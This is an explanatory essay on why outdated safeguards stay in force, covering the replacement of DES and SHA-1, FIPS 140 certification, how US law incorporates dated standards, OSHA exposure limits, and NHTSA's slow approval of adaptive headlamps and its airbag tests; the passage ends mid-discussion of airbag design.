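The Data Encryption Standard (DES) was the US government's approved method of encrypting unclassified data, and banks around the world adopted it. NIST's predecessor issued it in 1977 as a Federal Information Processing Standard. Its 56-bit key had about 72 quadrillion possible values. Also in 1977, the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could try them all in a day.

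The Data Encryption Standard (DES) was due for review every five years. The US government reaffirmed it in 1983, 1988 and 1993, although computers were becoming cheaper. In 1997 volunteers linked thousands of computers over the internet and found a DES key. A year later the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found one in 56 hours.

NIST had started looking for a successor to DES in January 1997. It invited cryptographers from any country to submit designs and to attack each other's. Fifteen designs met its requirements. NIST chose a Belgian one in 2000 and published it as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in November 2001. It withdrew DES in May 2005, about seven years after the Foundation had broken it with a machine built on a modest budget.

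In the meantime, organizations could use Triple DES, which applies DES three times with different keys. It let them keep much of their existing equipment and gave them far more protection than DES alone. This stopgap remained in use after the DES standard was withdrawn. NIST allowed federal agencies to encrypt new data with Triple DES until the end of 2023, 22 years after AES appeared.

A law can also weaken encryption by limiting the length of the key. Leverett and colleagues blame such export controls for weak encryption in the remote keys of many cars, which thieves can defeat by trying every possibility. A committee could not have solved this problem by replacing the algorithm while the legal limit remained.

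SHA-1, a hash function that NIST published in 1995, reduces a file of any size to a short fingerprint. A digital signature usually covers the fingerprint, not the file. If an attacker can make a harmless file and a harmful file with the same fingerprint (a collision), a signature on the harmless file will also appear valid on the harmful one.

Finding a collision in SHA-1 by brute force should take about 2⁸⁰ steps. In 2005 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues described a way to do it in about 2⁶⁹, roughly one two-thousandth of the work. The attack was not yet practical, and NIST had already published a replacement, the SHA-2 family, in 2002. In 2006 NIST told federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for most digital signatures by the end of 2010, and it later extended the deadline to the end of 2013.

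Researchers at Google and the Dutch research institute CWI produced the first public collision in February 2017. In December 2022 NIST announced that SHA-1 should be phased out of all remaining uses by the end of 2030, 25 years after Wang's result. The 25-year gap overstates the danger, because some of those uses do not depend on preventing collisions. Signatures do, and for them the wait was less than nine years and ended before the first public collision.

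### Certificates that cover an old version

A sound algorithm can still fail to protect data if the software that runs it has flaws. US federal agencies that encrypt sensitive information must therefore use hardware or software modules that have passed tests under FIPS 140. An accredited laboratory tests each module, and NIST and its Canadian partner then issue a certificate.

The second edition, FIPS 140-2, dates from 2001. NIST began work on the third in 2005 and published drafts in 2007 and 2009, but did not approve FIPS 140-3 until 2019. By then it had given up on writing its own full set of requirements and adopted an ISO/IEC standard that was based on FIPS 140-2. ISO and IEC have since revised that standard, but FIPS 140-3 still cites the 2012 edition.

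NIST phased in FIPS 140-3, allowing laboratories to test against it from September 2020 and ending new submissions under FIPS 140-2 in 2022. The remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates stay active through September 21, 2026, then move to a historical list. An agency may keep a module on that list in an existing system if it accepts the risk, but should not buy one for a new system. FIPS 140-2 thus remained in use for 25 years after its publication, including seven after its successor was approved.

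A certificate covers only the version of a module that the laboratory tested. If the maker corrects a security flaw, the new version has to be validated. Until then, a customer may have to choose between a certified module with a known flaw and a safer one without a certificate. The maker also has to pay for the extra testing, so it has a reason to save up small fixes or leave them out.

OpenSSL is a free encryption library used across the internet. In 2013 its developers learned that one random number generator in their validated module did not work at all. The module had passed its tests, and apparently nobody had tried to use the generator. The developers decided not to repair it, because changing a validated module took considerable money and effort, and planned to remove it instead. The fault did little harm, since the generator was suspected of containing a deliberate weakness. But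 fixing a fault in a part that people relied on would have taken the same money and effort.

NIST later introduced a faster route for modules changed to fix a publicly listed vulnerability. This reduces, but doesn't remove, the penalty for fixing a flaw. Leverett and colleagues expected the same difficulty to spread to cars and medical devices, because regulators approve these products before sale, but their software may need security updates for decades.

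### Preparing for the next replacement

Replacing an algorithm is easier if the system around it can work with more than one. When a browser connects to a website, for example, the two agree on an encryption method that both support. The website can therefore add a new method without cutting off visitors who have only the old one, and early adopters avoid most of the incompatibility that Farrell and Saloner described.

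The same flexibility can keep a weak method in use. In 2015 researchers described an attack called Logjam, in which someone who controls part of the network tricks a browser and a website into using weak encryption left over from the US export rules of the 1990s. Many servers still supported this encryption, although hardly any legitimate visitors needed it. Systems that can add a new safeguard therefore also need a date for switching off the old one.

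Browser makers and the companies that issue website certificates set such dates for SHA-1. The issuers agreed to stop using it for new public certificates from January 2016, and Google's Chrome browser began rejecting the remaining SHA-1 certificates in January 2017, a month before the first public collision. A website owner who ignored the date risked losing visitors, whatever competitors did. The date worked like the mandated switch in the two-firm example, even though no legislature imposed it.

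A retirement date is only useful if a replacement is available. The government kept DES through its five-year reviews partly because it had no approved successor ready. By contrast, agencies already had SHA-2 when SHA-1 began to fail.

NIST is trying to replace the algorithms that most systems use to exchange keys and sign documents before anyone can break them. A sufficiently large quantum computer could do so. NIST started a public competition for replacements in 2016 and published the first three standards in August 2024. A draft timetable from November 2024 would end federal use of the vulnerable algorithms by 2035. In 2025 NIST also selected a backup for one of the new standards, based on different mathematics, in case the first choice fails.

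SIKE, one of the candidates, shows why a backup is needed. It had survived several years of public examination before two researchers in Belgium broke it in 2022 with an attack that took about an hour on a single processor core. If NIST had standardized SIKE early to save time, it would have had to start another replacement immediately.

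## What happens when law copies a standard

When a standards body publishes a new edition of a standard, American law usually keeps the old one. For example, laboratories test whether car parts resist rust by exposing them to salt spray, using a method called B117 from the standards organization ASTM. NHTSA's *Matter incorporated by reference* (2025), the section of the federal code that lists the documents the vehicle rules cite, includes four editions of B117. Laboratories must use the 1964 edition for warning triangles, the 1973 edition for lamps and seat belts, the 1997 edition for wheelchair lifts, and the 2003 edition for brake hoses and mirrors.

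### Why the law names one edition

Laws cite a specific edition of a standard partly to give fair notice. A manufacturer has to know what the law requires before it designs a product, and a reference to one edition cannot change without a public announcement. Federal law also lets an agency cite a document instead of printing it only if the people affected can reasonably obtain it, so NHTSA and the National Archives keep copies of every document on the list, including the 1964 salt spray method.

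People may still have to pay for a standard that the law cites. Petitioners asked the government to allow citations only of standards that anyone can read online for free. The Office of the Federal Register, which approves these citations, refused in *Incorporation by Reference* (2014). Private publishers hold the copyright in many standards, and the office feared that agencies would have to write their own if it agreed. Instead, it told agencies to summarize each standard they cite and explain how people can get it.

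The other reason is that if a rule required carmakers to follow the latest edition of an SAE standard, an SAE committee could change their legal duties by publishing a new edition. American courts have long distrusted giving private groups this kind of power to make law. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a statute that let some coal producers and miners set wages and hours for the rest of the industry.

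Scribner (2018), in *Modernizing Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards*, criticizes federal rules for locking old standards into law. But he calls the ban on automatic updates understandable, because such updates would arguably hand government power to private bodies and bypass public comment. The ban also protects the public if a committee weakens a test, since the stricter edition stays in force until the agency decides otherwise.

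### Dated and undated references

A law can cite a standard with a dated reference, which names one edition, or an undated reference, which means whichever edition is current. Suppose a law cites a fire test for smoke alarms published in 2015, and in 2025 the standards committee adds a test that a new kind of sensor can pass. If the reference is dated, the sensor's maker has to wait for the government to amend the law. If it is undated, the new test applies as soon as the committee publishes it, but an alarm that was lawful the day before may then fail unless the law or the standard allows a transition period.

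The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, explains in *Adoption of Recommendations* (2012) that US federal agencies may use only dated references in their regulations. Canadian regulations may also cite an independent body's standard as the body amends it. This removes the wait for a legal amendment, but the Canadian government then has to watch for new editions it doesn't want.

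An undated reference can also enter American law indirectly, when an agency cites one edition of a standard that itself refers to other standards without giving dates. The Conference advised agencies to explain the legal effect of these second-level references.

### How far the vehicle rules have fallen behind

The best-known figure comes from Scribner's paper, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group that campaigns for less regulation. Scribner counted 257 outside standards in 73 federal vehicle safety rules, with a median edition year of 1980. A shorter version for WIRED, the institute's *Outdated Auto Safety Regulations Threaten the Self-Driving Revolution*, gave the age as "half of them dating back before 1980".

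The code's own list is shorter and slightly newer. The 2025 text lists 121 documents, and 48 of them (40 percent) date from before 1980. The share rises to 44 percent without the 11 documents that are NHTSA's own drawings and parts lists.

Scribner took the figure of 257 from a federal database that was last updated in August 2016 and may count some standards more than once. NIST, which runs the database, now shows 20,137 entries across all agencies for only 8,502 different standards. In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Matters Incorporated by Reference* (2012), NHTSA admitted that its own central list was incomplete and not regularly updated.

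A rule can cite fewer standards without updating its requirements. NHTSA's 2007 rewrite of the headlamp rule, for example, removed many citations but kept the old requirements.

The age of a citation is also weak evidence of harm. The list includes a color diagram from 1931 that laboratories still use, a 1956 specification for Portland cement, and military specifications for the shoes that crash-test dummies wear. Newer editions of these would probably not save any lives. To show lock-in, a critic would have to find a later edition with a better safeguard that the old edition blocks. Scribner's main example is adaptive headlamps, which dim only the part of the beam that would dazzle another driver.

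In January 2026, NHTSA asked the public to identify "vestigial" rules, those that no longer serve a purpose. It received nearly forty comments, which pointed to many provisions that may be outdated, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026).

### The steps of a rule change

An agency normally has to go through notice-and-comment rulemaking to adopt a new edition of a standard. The table follows one successful change, NHTSA's replacement of its roof strength standard, which protects people when a car rolls over.

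| Step | What the agency must do | Roof strength |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Test designs and estimate costs and benefits; it may ask the public for information | Request for comments in October 2001 |
| Proposal | Publish a draft with reasons, after White House review if the rule is significant | August 2005 |
| Comments | Consider objections and answer the important ones | Revised proposal and more comments in 2008 |
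| Final rule | Justify its choices, pass any second White House review and report to Congress | May 2009 |
| Court review | Defend its evidence and reasoning if someone sues | An appeals court upheld the rule in 2013 |
| Phase-in | Give manufacturers time to redesign | Full compliance by model year 2016 |
| Removing the old text | Propose the deletion, take comments and issue another final rule | May 2025 to June 2026 |

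Each step gives opponents a chance to challenge the evidence. By statute, a vehicle standard must be practicable, meet a need for safety and set objective criteria, so NHTSA has to show that manufacturers can comply and that a laboratory can measure the result. The GW Regulatory Studies Center says the technology must be fairly mature before an agency can write a reliable test for it. If the agency changes its plan too much after public comment, it has to propose the rule again. A court can send the final rule back if the agency ignored an important problem or failed to explain its choice.

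The first roof standard took effect in September 1973. In the test, a machine pressed a steel plate against one side of the roof with a force of up to one and a half times the car's weight, and the roof could give way by no more than five inches. The new standard doubled the force to three times the weight for most passenger vehicles and required the test on both sides. NHTSA estimated that it would save 135 lives a year once every vehicle on the road complied.

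This change was easier than replacing a mirror with a camera, partly because NHTSA kept the same basic test and raised the required roof strength. Some safety groups wanted a test in which the car rolls. The old standard was also only a minimum, so carmakers could build stronger roofs before it changed. Congress also helped by ordering NHTSA in 2005 to upgrade the standard. Even so, about 14 years passed between the first request for comments and full compliance.

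The old standard stayed in the code for another decade. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards No. 216; Roof Crush Resistance* (2026) removed it, about a year after NHTSA proposed to. The only comment came from the Chinese government, which asked NHTSA to give vehicles that met the old standard two more years. NHTSA replied that all vehicles had needed to meet the new one since model year 2016.

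When NHTSA deleted a rule that no new car relied on, it still had to address twelve sets of legal requirements, including those on small businesses, the environment, Native American tribes and paperwork. It covered most of them in a paragraph or two, usually by explaining why the requirement did not apply. These analyses seem to take little work for a simple change, but they take much longer when a rule affects many firms and the evidence is in dispute.

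Agencies have some shortcuts for handling new editions of a standard. In direct final rulemaking, an agency publishes a rule that takes effect unless someone objects, and the Administrative Conference recommends this for uncontroversial new editions. Some agencies choose not to penalize firms for following a newer edition that the agency considers at least as good as the old one. A few statutes require the agency to decide on each new edition by a deadline.

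### Workplace exposure limits

In May 1971, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, set limits on how much of several hundred chemicals workers may breathe. Congress had allowed OSHA to adopt existing standards without ordinary rulemaking for its first two years, and OSHA copied most of the limits from a 1968 list by a private association, the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH). The ACGIH reviews its list every year, but OSHA's copy stayed the same.

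In 2015 the head of OSHA, David Michaels, called the limits "dangerously out of date". ISHN's *OSHA* (2015), a trade magazine report, said that OSHA had not updated 95 percent of them since 1971. FACOSH (2019), a federal advisory council on the safety of government workers, still described the limits as unchanged. It proposed that federal agencies require their contractors to use the most protective feasible limit.

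OSHA tried to catch up in 1989 with a single rule that tightened 212 limits and added 164 new ones, drawing largely on the ACGIH's newer values. Industry groups sued because they thought some limits were too strict, and unions sued because they thought others were too weak. In 1992 a federal appeals court threw out the entire rule, which brought the 1971 limits back into force. The judges held that OSHA had to show, for each chemical, that the old exposure level posed a significant risk and that the affected industries could meet the new limit.

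Old legal limits don't prohibit better protection, since employers may keep exposure below them. But these limits harm workers whose employers do only what the law requires.

*Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 58 significant OSHA standards issued between 1981 and 2010. They took between 15 months and 19 years to develop and issue, with an average of 7 years and 9 months, according to testimony to the Senate HELP Committee. Insurance Journal's *OSHA Hit for Taking Too Long to Adopt Workplace Safety Rules* (2012) reported that a quarter took more than a decade. GAO blamed the delays on added procedures, changing priorities and the strict evidence requirements that courts apply to OSHA.

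OSHA issued 47 of these standards in the 1980s and 1990s but only 11 afterwards. Over the full 30 years, it averaged about two a year. At that pace, updating 400 exposure limits one at a time would take 200 years, even if OSHA did nothing else.

Changing a single exposure limit can take decades. In 1974 the government's workplace research institute recommended limiting silica dust, which causes lung disease and cancer, to 50 micrograms per cubic meter of air. OSHA had not yet proposed a new limit when GAO published its study, and it did not adopt the recommended one until 2016.

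Delay also leaves people at risk when no earlier safeguard exists. According to the Senate testimony, federal accident investigators asked OSHA for a rule to prevent dust explosions in factories. Two years later, a sugar dust explosion at a Georgia refinery killed 14 workers. A rule might not have prevented it, since even a fast rulemaking could have taken longer than two years. But OSHA still had no such rule in 2012, nearly six years after the request.

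### Whether procedure causes the delay

Legal scholars use "ossification" for the idea that procedure has made rulemaking slow and rigid. Thomas McGarity, a law professor, made the best-known case for it in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (1992). He argued that Congress, the White House and the courts had each added demands until agencies avoided rulemaking where they could and became reluctant to reopen finished rules. That reluctance matters most for replacing a safeguard. McGarity relied on court decisions and the experience of particular agencies, and did not measure how long a large sample of rules took.

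Congress created NHTSA in 1966 mainly to write rules that would force carmakers to adopt safer technology. In *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst describe how the agency had largely given up rulemaking by the mid-1980s and was ordering recalls of defective cars instead. They attribute the change to heavy losses in court, where judges overturned rules before they took effect but readily upheld recalls. In 1972, for example, an appeals court sent back a rule on automatic restraints because NHTSA had not specified the test dummy precisely enough.

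A recall can fix a dangerous fault in cars already sold, but it cannot easily make every manufacturer adopt a better safeguard. If Mashaw and Harfst are right, court review delayed individual rules and also shifted the agency's effort to recalls, which leave old standards in place. They also attribute these changes partly to the policies of the Reagan administration, which opposed new regulation in the 1980s.

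Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested the idea statistically in two papers. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010) analyzed thousands of federal rules and found that those subject to more procedures generally did not take longer to get from proposal to final rule. Some procedures were associated with faster completion. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012) examined the Interior Department's rules from 1950 to 1990, when procedural demands grew, and found only weak and mixed evidence that rulemaking had become slower or rarer.

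The two sides measured different periods. Counting from the proposal leaves out the years an agency spends gathering evidence beforehand. The roof strength rule took less than four years from proposal to final rule, but more than seven from the first request for comments. For the electric vehicle rule, the figures are 12 and 19 years. GAO's average for OSHA includes time spent developing a rule before its proposal, which may partly explain why it differs from the Yackees' results.

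Their method also misses rules that agencies never proposed. If the 1992 defeat discouraged OSHA from trying again to update all its exposure limits, the missing rule would not appear in data on how fast agencies finish their proposals. On the other hand, McGarity, Mashaw and Harfst drew on agencies whose rules are unusually technical and contested, so their findings may not describe rulemaking in general.

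Replacing a safeguard is often technical and contested, and the historical evidence is probably the better guide to such changes. The Yackees' results are more relevant to routine updates, such as a new edition of the salt spray test, and suggest that NHTSA could finish one fairly quickly after proposing it. Many of the oldest citations may therefore survive because updating them would bring little benefit and the agency spends its staff time on other work.

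## Car rules that kept a better design out

The US headlamp standard kept adaptive headlamps, a promising safety device, off American roads for years, so it did more harm than an old salt spray test. European regulators allowed adaptive headlamps in 2006. The United States followed in 2022, but by August 2026 only two carmakers sold them in the US.

### A beam with a moving shadow

Headlamps have to light the road without dazzling other drivers, so carmakers have traditionally used two beams. The lower beam lights the area near the car and sends less light into the distance, where it would hit other drivers' eyes. The upper beam lights the distance too, but drivers should use it only when no other vehicle is close. Most drivers use the upper beam too little, according to research cited in NHTSA's *Lamps, Reflective Devices, and Associated Equipment, Adaptive Driving Beam Headlamps* (2022),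 the rule that allowed adaptive lamps.

An adaptive headlamp dims only the part of its upper beam that would shine at other vehicles. Software uses a camera to detect another vehicle's lights, then dims or switches off the LEDs that point at it, adjusting them as the vehicle moves. The other driver gets about as much light as from a lower beam, while a pedestrian at the roadside can stay in the brighter light. The automatic high beams already common in the United States switch the whole beam, so the driver loses all the extra light even for a single oncoming car.

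Each headlamp on Rivian's electric vehicles has 35 LEDs, according to Axios' *Rivian's smart headlights outshine in the U.S.* The supplier Forvia Hella makes versions with 48 to 16,000 LEDs. A reporter for the trade publication Mobility Engineering Technology rode behind the 48-LED and 16,000-LED versions and found that the 48-LED one cast a shadow nearly as well as the other.

### Why a rule for two beams excluded it

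Standard 108 had no category for a beam between upper and lower. One clause required a switch for changing between the two beams and prohibited lighting both at once for more than a moment. The standard also had a separate table of light limits for each beam. An adaptive lamp often lights the lower beam and parts of the upper beam together, and the result may meet neither set of limits.

The standard's text did not mention adaptive lamps, so carmakers could not be sure that it excluded them. Some argued that the lamps were supplemental lighting, which the standard allows if it does not impair the required lamps. The uncertainty had much the same effect as a ban until 2018, when NHTSA first addressed the question formally and tentatively concluded that the standard prohibited the lamps.

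### Where the years went

| Part of the lag | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering evidence | Regulators accepted the lamps by 2006 | NHTSA published studies in 2012 and 2015 and accepted the safety case in 2018 |
| Revising the standard | Regulators used a test drive and did not wait for an industry test | SAE published a test, J3069, in June 2016 |
| Changing the law | 2006 | Toyota petitioned in March 2013; NHTSA proposed a rule in October 2018 and issued it in February 2022 |
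| Changing products | First cars around 2012 | First cars in 2024; two carmakers by August 2026 |

Almost nine years passed between Toyota's petition and the final rule, and NHTSA took five and a half of them to issue a proposal. NHTSA classified the final rule as not significant and the White House did not review it, so White House review does not explain the time from proposal to final rule.

A November 2021 infrastructure law ordered NHTSA to allow adaptive headlamps within two years, and the agency issued its final rule about three months later. NHTSA had been working on the rule since long before then, so the order may have sped up the last step but cannot have done much more.

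European carmakers also took about six years to start selling the lamps after regulators allowed them. Some of the delay in selling them in America could therefore be ordinary engineering time, although several companies had working systems on European roads by 2022.

The starting date for the replacement lag depends on what counts as good evidence. NHTSA said it could not estimate how many crashes adaptive lamps would prevent, partly because it is hard to tell whether darkness or a tired driver caused a crash late at night. But the lamps should still help, because drivers who see further have more time to react. The lag is eight years so far if counted from 2018, when NHTSA accepted this reasoning, and 20 if counted from the European approval.

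### Two exemption requests

Volkswagen asked NHTSA in 2016 for a temporary exemption to sell Audi A7s with adaptive lamps, and BMW made a similar request for its i8 in 2017. Both argued that an exemption would make it easier to evaluate a new safety feature on the road. The law would have limited each company to 2,500 cars a year for two years, according to Consumer Reports' *CU comments to NHTSA on adaptive driving beam petitions*. Consumer Reports supported both requests, with conditions, because the cars would show how the lamps performed in American traffic.

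NHTSA asked for more information in March 2018 and received it, but took nearly four more years to decide. It refused both exemption requests in *Denial of Petitions for Temporary Exemption From FMVSS No. 108* (2022), calling them unnecessary because the final rule published the same day changed the standard to allow adaptive lamps.

That was only partly true for the two companies. The new rule allowed lamps that passed its tests, but NHTSA acknowledged that existing systems might need some modification. It also said that, given the information the companies had provided, exempting them from the new tests would not be in the public interest. As a result, NHTSA designed its tests without data from the cars that the exemptions would have allowed, up to 10,000 in all.

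### Why legal permission was not enough

The 2022 rule requires an adaptive headlamp to pass a track test on the vehicle that will carry it. The car drives toward a stand fitted with real headlamps or taillamps from a common vehicle. Sensors on the stand measure how much light would reach another driver, directly or through the mirrors. The test has eight scenarios, on straight roads and curves.

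Under the 2018 proposal, an oncoming driver could receive up to 3.1 lux (a measure of the light falling on a surface) at 15 to 30 meters, but only 0.3 lux beyond 120 meters. SAE's test has almost the same limits, but it checks them at only four distances, simulates curves on a straight track and makes an allowance for cars whose ordinary lamps are already bright.

Suppose the glare limit is 0.3 lux and a car's ordinary lower beam puts 0.4 lux on the sensor. SAE's test lets the adaptive beam reach 125 percent of the lower beam, or 0.5 lux. NHTSA's rule limits it to 0.3 lux, ignoring excesses of a tenth of a second or less. An adaptive lamp can therefore fail NHTSA's test even if it dazzles other drivers no more than the legal lamp it would replace.

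When NHTSA put the ordinary lower beams of three cars through the new test, only a Ford Fusion passed every scenario. A Lexus failed several, and a Volvo failed on right-hand curves. The Fusion and the Volvo were standard American models, but the Lexus was a European one that its maker had modified to produce American beam patterns. Standard 108 tests ordinary lower beams only in a laboratory, so the failures had no legal consequences.

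European adaptive headlights face other obstacles in the United States. Some reduce glare further by dimming the area around other vehicles below the level of a lower beam, but the American rule requires at least the lower beam's minimum brightness there. NHTSA kept that minimum because it has no test for a system that dims the road by mistake. It also kept its limit on the upper beam, which Mobility Engineering Technology gives as 75,000 candela per lamp, compared with about 200,000 in the EU.

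A BMW spokesman told Axios that meeting the American requirements takes new hardware and software, and an Audi spokesman said that "everyone has to redesign their system." Forvia Hella complains that each car model has to pass separately in the United States, whereas European approval of a headlamp covers every car that uses it. The difference may be smaller than that, since NHTSA says European approval includes a test drive of the whole vehicle.

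In 2024, Rivian became the first company to sell the lamps in the United States. It designed them from scratch for the American test and revised its software every two weeks until they passed. Tesla, the only other seller in August 2026, offers the feature on newer vehicles with suitable lamps. Audi planned to add the lamps to two American models by the end of that year. Companies can therefore meet the rule, but it removes much of the advantage that those with proven European systems would otherwise have had.

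The end of the sealed-beam requirement went more smoothly. Sealed beams were an improvement when American carmakers adopted them in 1940, because sealing the lamp kept dirt and moisture off the reflector. NHTSA allowed replaceable bulbs in 1983 after Ford petitioned, and Ford used them on a Lincoln for the 1984 model year. Ford's lamp met the new rule, whereas the lamps Audi and BMW had did not meet the 2022 rule.

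### The dispute over glare

NHTSA's main reason for a strict test is that an adaptive lamp can make mistakes. If the software misses an oncoming car, the lamp may shine an upper beam into the eyes of that car's driver, who did not choose the lamp and gains nothing from it. The public also complained about glare long before adaptive lamps. A request for comments in 2001 drew more than 5,000 responses, mostly about glare at night.

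American law requires objective criteria, so NHTSA could not simply copy the European test, in which an engineer drives the car on public roads and judges whether the lamps cause glare. SAE's test is objective, but NHTSA considered it unrealistic because it had no real curves. Many cameras cover only about 25 degrees to each side, so on a bend they may detect an oncoming car late.

In the 2021 law, Congress had also used SAE's test, defining an adaptive headlamp as one that meets the 2016 edition of J3069. NHTSA decided that it could still add requirements, because another statute obliges it to make every standard meet the need for safety, and because a manufacturer could design a lamp that met both J3069 and NHTSA's rule.

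NHTSA made concessions to industry. Its 2018 proposal called for tests with real vehicles, some of them moving, in a long list of maneuvers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, calculated that testing every scenario with every type of vehicle would take 272 tests. The final rule replaced the vehicles with stands and cut the list to eight scenarios.

IIHS still thinks NHTSA put too much weight on glare and too little on seeing the road. IIHS research has found that glare contributes to far fewer crashes than poor visibility, according to Reuters' *US agency to rewrite rules to address vehicle headlight glare* (2026). Matthew Brumbelow, an IIHS engineer, told Axios that to meet the American rule, manufacturers would probably have to build a system that is "more complex and less effective at the same time."

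Michael Larson, a General Motors engineer who chaired SAE's task force on adaptive headlamps, told Mobility Engineering Technology that NHTSA derived its limits from headlamps mounted about 620 millimeters above the road, lower than anyone mounts them now. Carmakers and suppliers would save money under an easier test, so the criticism from IIHS carries more weight. But the IIHS crash figures are inconclusive, because they come from roads where nearly all cars have ordinary headlamps and cannot show how often a badly designed adaptive lamp would cause a crash. Comparing night crashes in Europe between similar cars with and without adaptive headlamps would provide better evidence.

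Twelve companies and organizations, including IIHS, Toyota and SAE's lighting group, petitioned NHTSA to change its rule on adaptive driving beam headlamps. NHTSA denied all the petitions in December 2024, nearly three years after issuing the rule (*Lamps, Reflective Devices, and Associated Equipment, Adaptive Driving Beam Headlamps*, 2024).

The new test could itself become outdated. Toyota and a carmakers' association asked for the option of testing with real vehicles instead of lamps on stands, because newer systems can recognize a vehicle by more than its lights. NHTSA denied the request, replying that lights are the one feature all vehicles share and that the adaptive system it tested had reacted to the stand much as it did to a real truck. But a system that looks for the shape of a whole car might not recognize the stand as a vehicle. The industry is partly responsible for this, since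 NHTSA dropped real vehicles from the test after manufacturers objected to them.

### Negotiating a new lighting rule

On October 6, 2026, NHTSA announced it would rewrite its lighting standards. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said in NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Moves to Modernize Outdated Vehicle Lighting Standards*, "Today's standards do not allow automakers to deploy the latest safety-improving lighting ..." NHTSA had said its 2022 rule struck an appropriate balance between visibility and glare, and it had refused to change the rule less than two years before Morrison's statement.

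NHTSA plans to use negotiated rulemaking, in which a committee of interested parties helps draft the rule before the agency proposes it. The committee will have up to 18 members from manufacturers, safety organizations, research institutions and engineering associations. NHTSA accepted nominations and comments until November 9. It last updated its lighting standards this way more than 25 years ago.

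According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *WCX*, an agency considering this procedure has to ask whether it can identify a limited number of affected interests, form a balanced committee and expect agreement within a fixed time. Headlamps probably meet the first condition on the industry side, where there are few manufacturers and suppliers. Drivers dazzled by headlamps are a much larger and less organized group, so safety organizations would have to speak for them.

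Early negotiation could prevent a repeat of 2022, when manufacturers learned the final details of the test only after NHTSA had settled them. It could also bring the same dispute into the committee. NHTSA wants to reduce glare while allowing newer lighting, some lawmakers want to limit headlamp brightness, and carmakers want the higher European limits. Even if the committee agrees quickly, the usual rulemaking steps still follow.

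### Rules that assume a human driver

Some vehicle rules are a barrier to automated vehicles because they were written on the assumption that a person would be driving, such as the requirement that brakes have a foot control. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* describes a review of 81 safety standards to find out how they apply to automated vehicles. The agency proposed several changes in 2026.

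| Standard | What it assumes | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 102, gear display | Someone needs to see which gear the car is in | March: no display required in automated vehicles without manual controls |
| 103 and 104, defrosters and wipers | Someone steers by looking through the windshield | March: adapt both standards to automated vehicles |
| 135, brakes | Someone presses a pedal | June: no manual brake control required in vehicles designed only for automated driving |
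| 108, lighting | Someone operates the lamps | October: cover vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals |

The simplest case is the requirement for a gear display. NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 to Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026) would keep the requirement only for cars that people can drive. The display has no safety purpose in a car whose passengers can't change gear.

NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 103 and FMVSS No. 104* (2026) covers windshield defrosters and wipers. Passengers in an automated car do not need a clear windshield to be safe, but a camera behind the glass might, and sensors elsewhere on the car also have to stay clean. If a regulator only removed the old requirement, nothing in the rule would protect the view that the car depends on.

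According to *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell, NHTSA proposed alternative brake tests for automated vehicles and asked for comments on how to define stopping distance and whether to stop requiring a friction-type parking brake. The comment period was due to end on July 27, but NHTSA extended it by 30 days at another law firm's request.

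The lighting proposal, announced on October 23, would also let carmakers add cyan lamps that show when an automated system is driving. The lamps would be optional, Potter reports in *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode*. NHTSA is proposing a color and position before many companies have chosen their own. This could prevent a confusing mixture of signals, but it may also lock in a design before anyone knows how well other road users understand it.

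None of these proposals appears to have become final by early December 2026. NHTSA published 14 final rules on one day in June, but Covington describes those as removing obsolete text.

It is unclear whether these rules have kept out a better safeguard. Popa (2026) points out in *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles* that the changes would help particular companies, including Tesla and Zoox, whose robotaxis have no pedals. But removing a pedal does not in itself make a car safer. Waymo already carries passengers in driverless cars with steering wheels and pedals, so a company can offer automated driving without waiting for the new rules. The old requirements mainly add cost and restrict the layout of the cabin. They would delay a safety gain only if automated cars crash less than human drivers and the cost of unused controls keeps some of those cars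 off the road.

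## Car rules that fixed a flawed test or an immature technology

The headlamp rule kept out a device already in use in Europe. NHTSA has also made the opposite mistake, requiring new safeguards before the technology was reliable or with tests that ignored some of the people at risk. Correcting such mistakes has taken from 17 months to several decades, depending largely on who had to correct them.

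### Airbags and the unbelted dummy

In the early 1980s, fewer than 15 percent of Americans wore seat belts. In 1983, the Supreme Court found that NHTSA had wrongly dropped a requirement that cars protect front-seat occupants who took no steps to protect themselves. The agency issued a new version in 1984, which carmakers could meet with airbags or belts that fastened automatically. Buyers preferred airbags, and in 1991 Congress made them compulsory.

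Under Standard 208, which covers crash protection, a car hit a rigid barrier at up to 30 mph with two dummies in the front seats, both the size of an average man. The car had to pass with the dummies belted and again with them unbelted. In both tests, the forces measured on the dummies' heads and chests had to stay below fixed limits.

The unbelted test pushed designers toward forceful airbags, as Kahane explains in *An Evaluation of the 1998-1999 Redesign of Frontal Air Bags* (2006), a report for NHTSA. When a car hits a barrier, the bumper stops at once, but the people inside stay in their seats for about 50 milliseconds. Anyone without a belt then flies forward at close to 30 mph. The bag has to fill before that happens and hold enough gas to stop a man's chest, so the gas must enter at high pressure. A seat belt helps stop the body, so a bag designed for belted people can be gentler.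 American cars also became smaller after 1973, which left even less time to fill the bag because small cars stop more abruptly.

An inflating airbag is most dangerous to someone within two or three inches of it. Babies in rear-facing seats were always close to the passenger airbag, unbelted children slid toward it when the driver braked, and short drivers often sat near the steering wheel. The test dummies sat in the normal position, so the test did not measure this danger. A carmaker could pass with a bag that would kill a child, and gained nothing in the test by fitting a gentler one.

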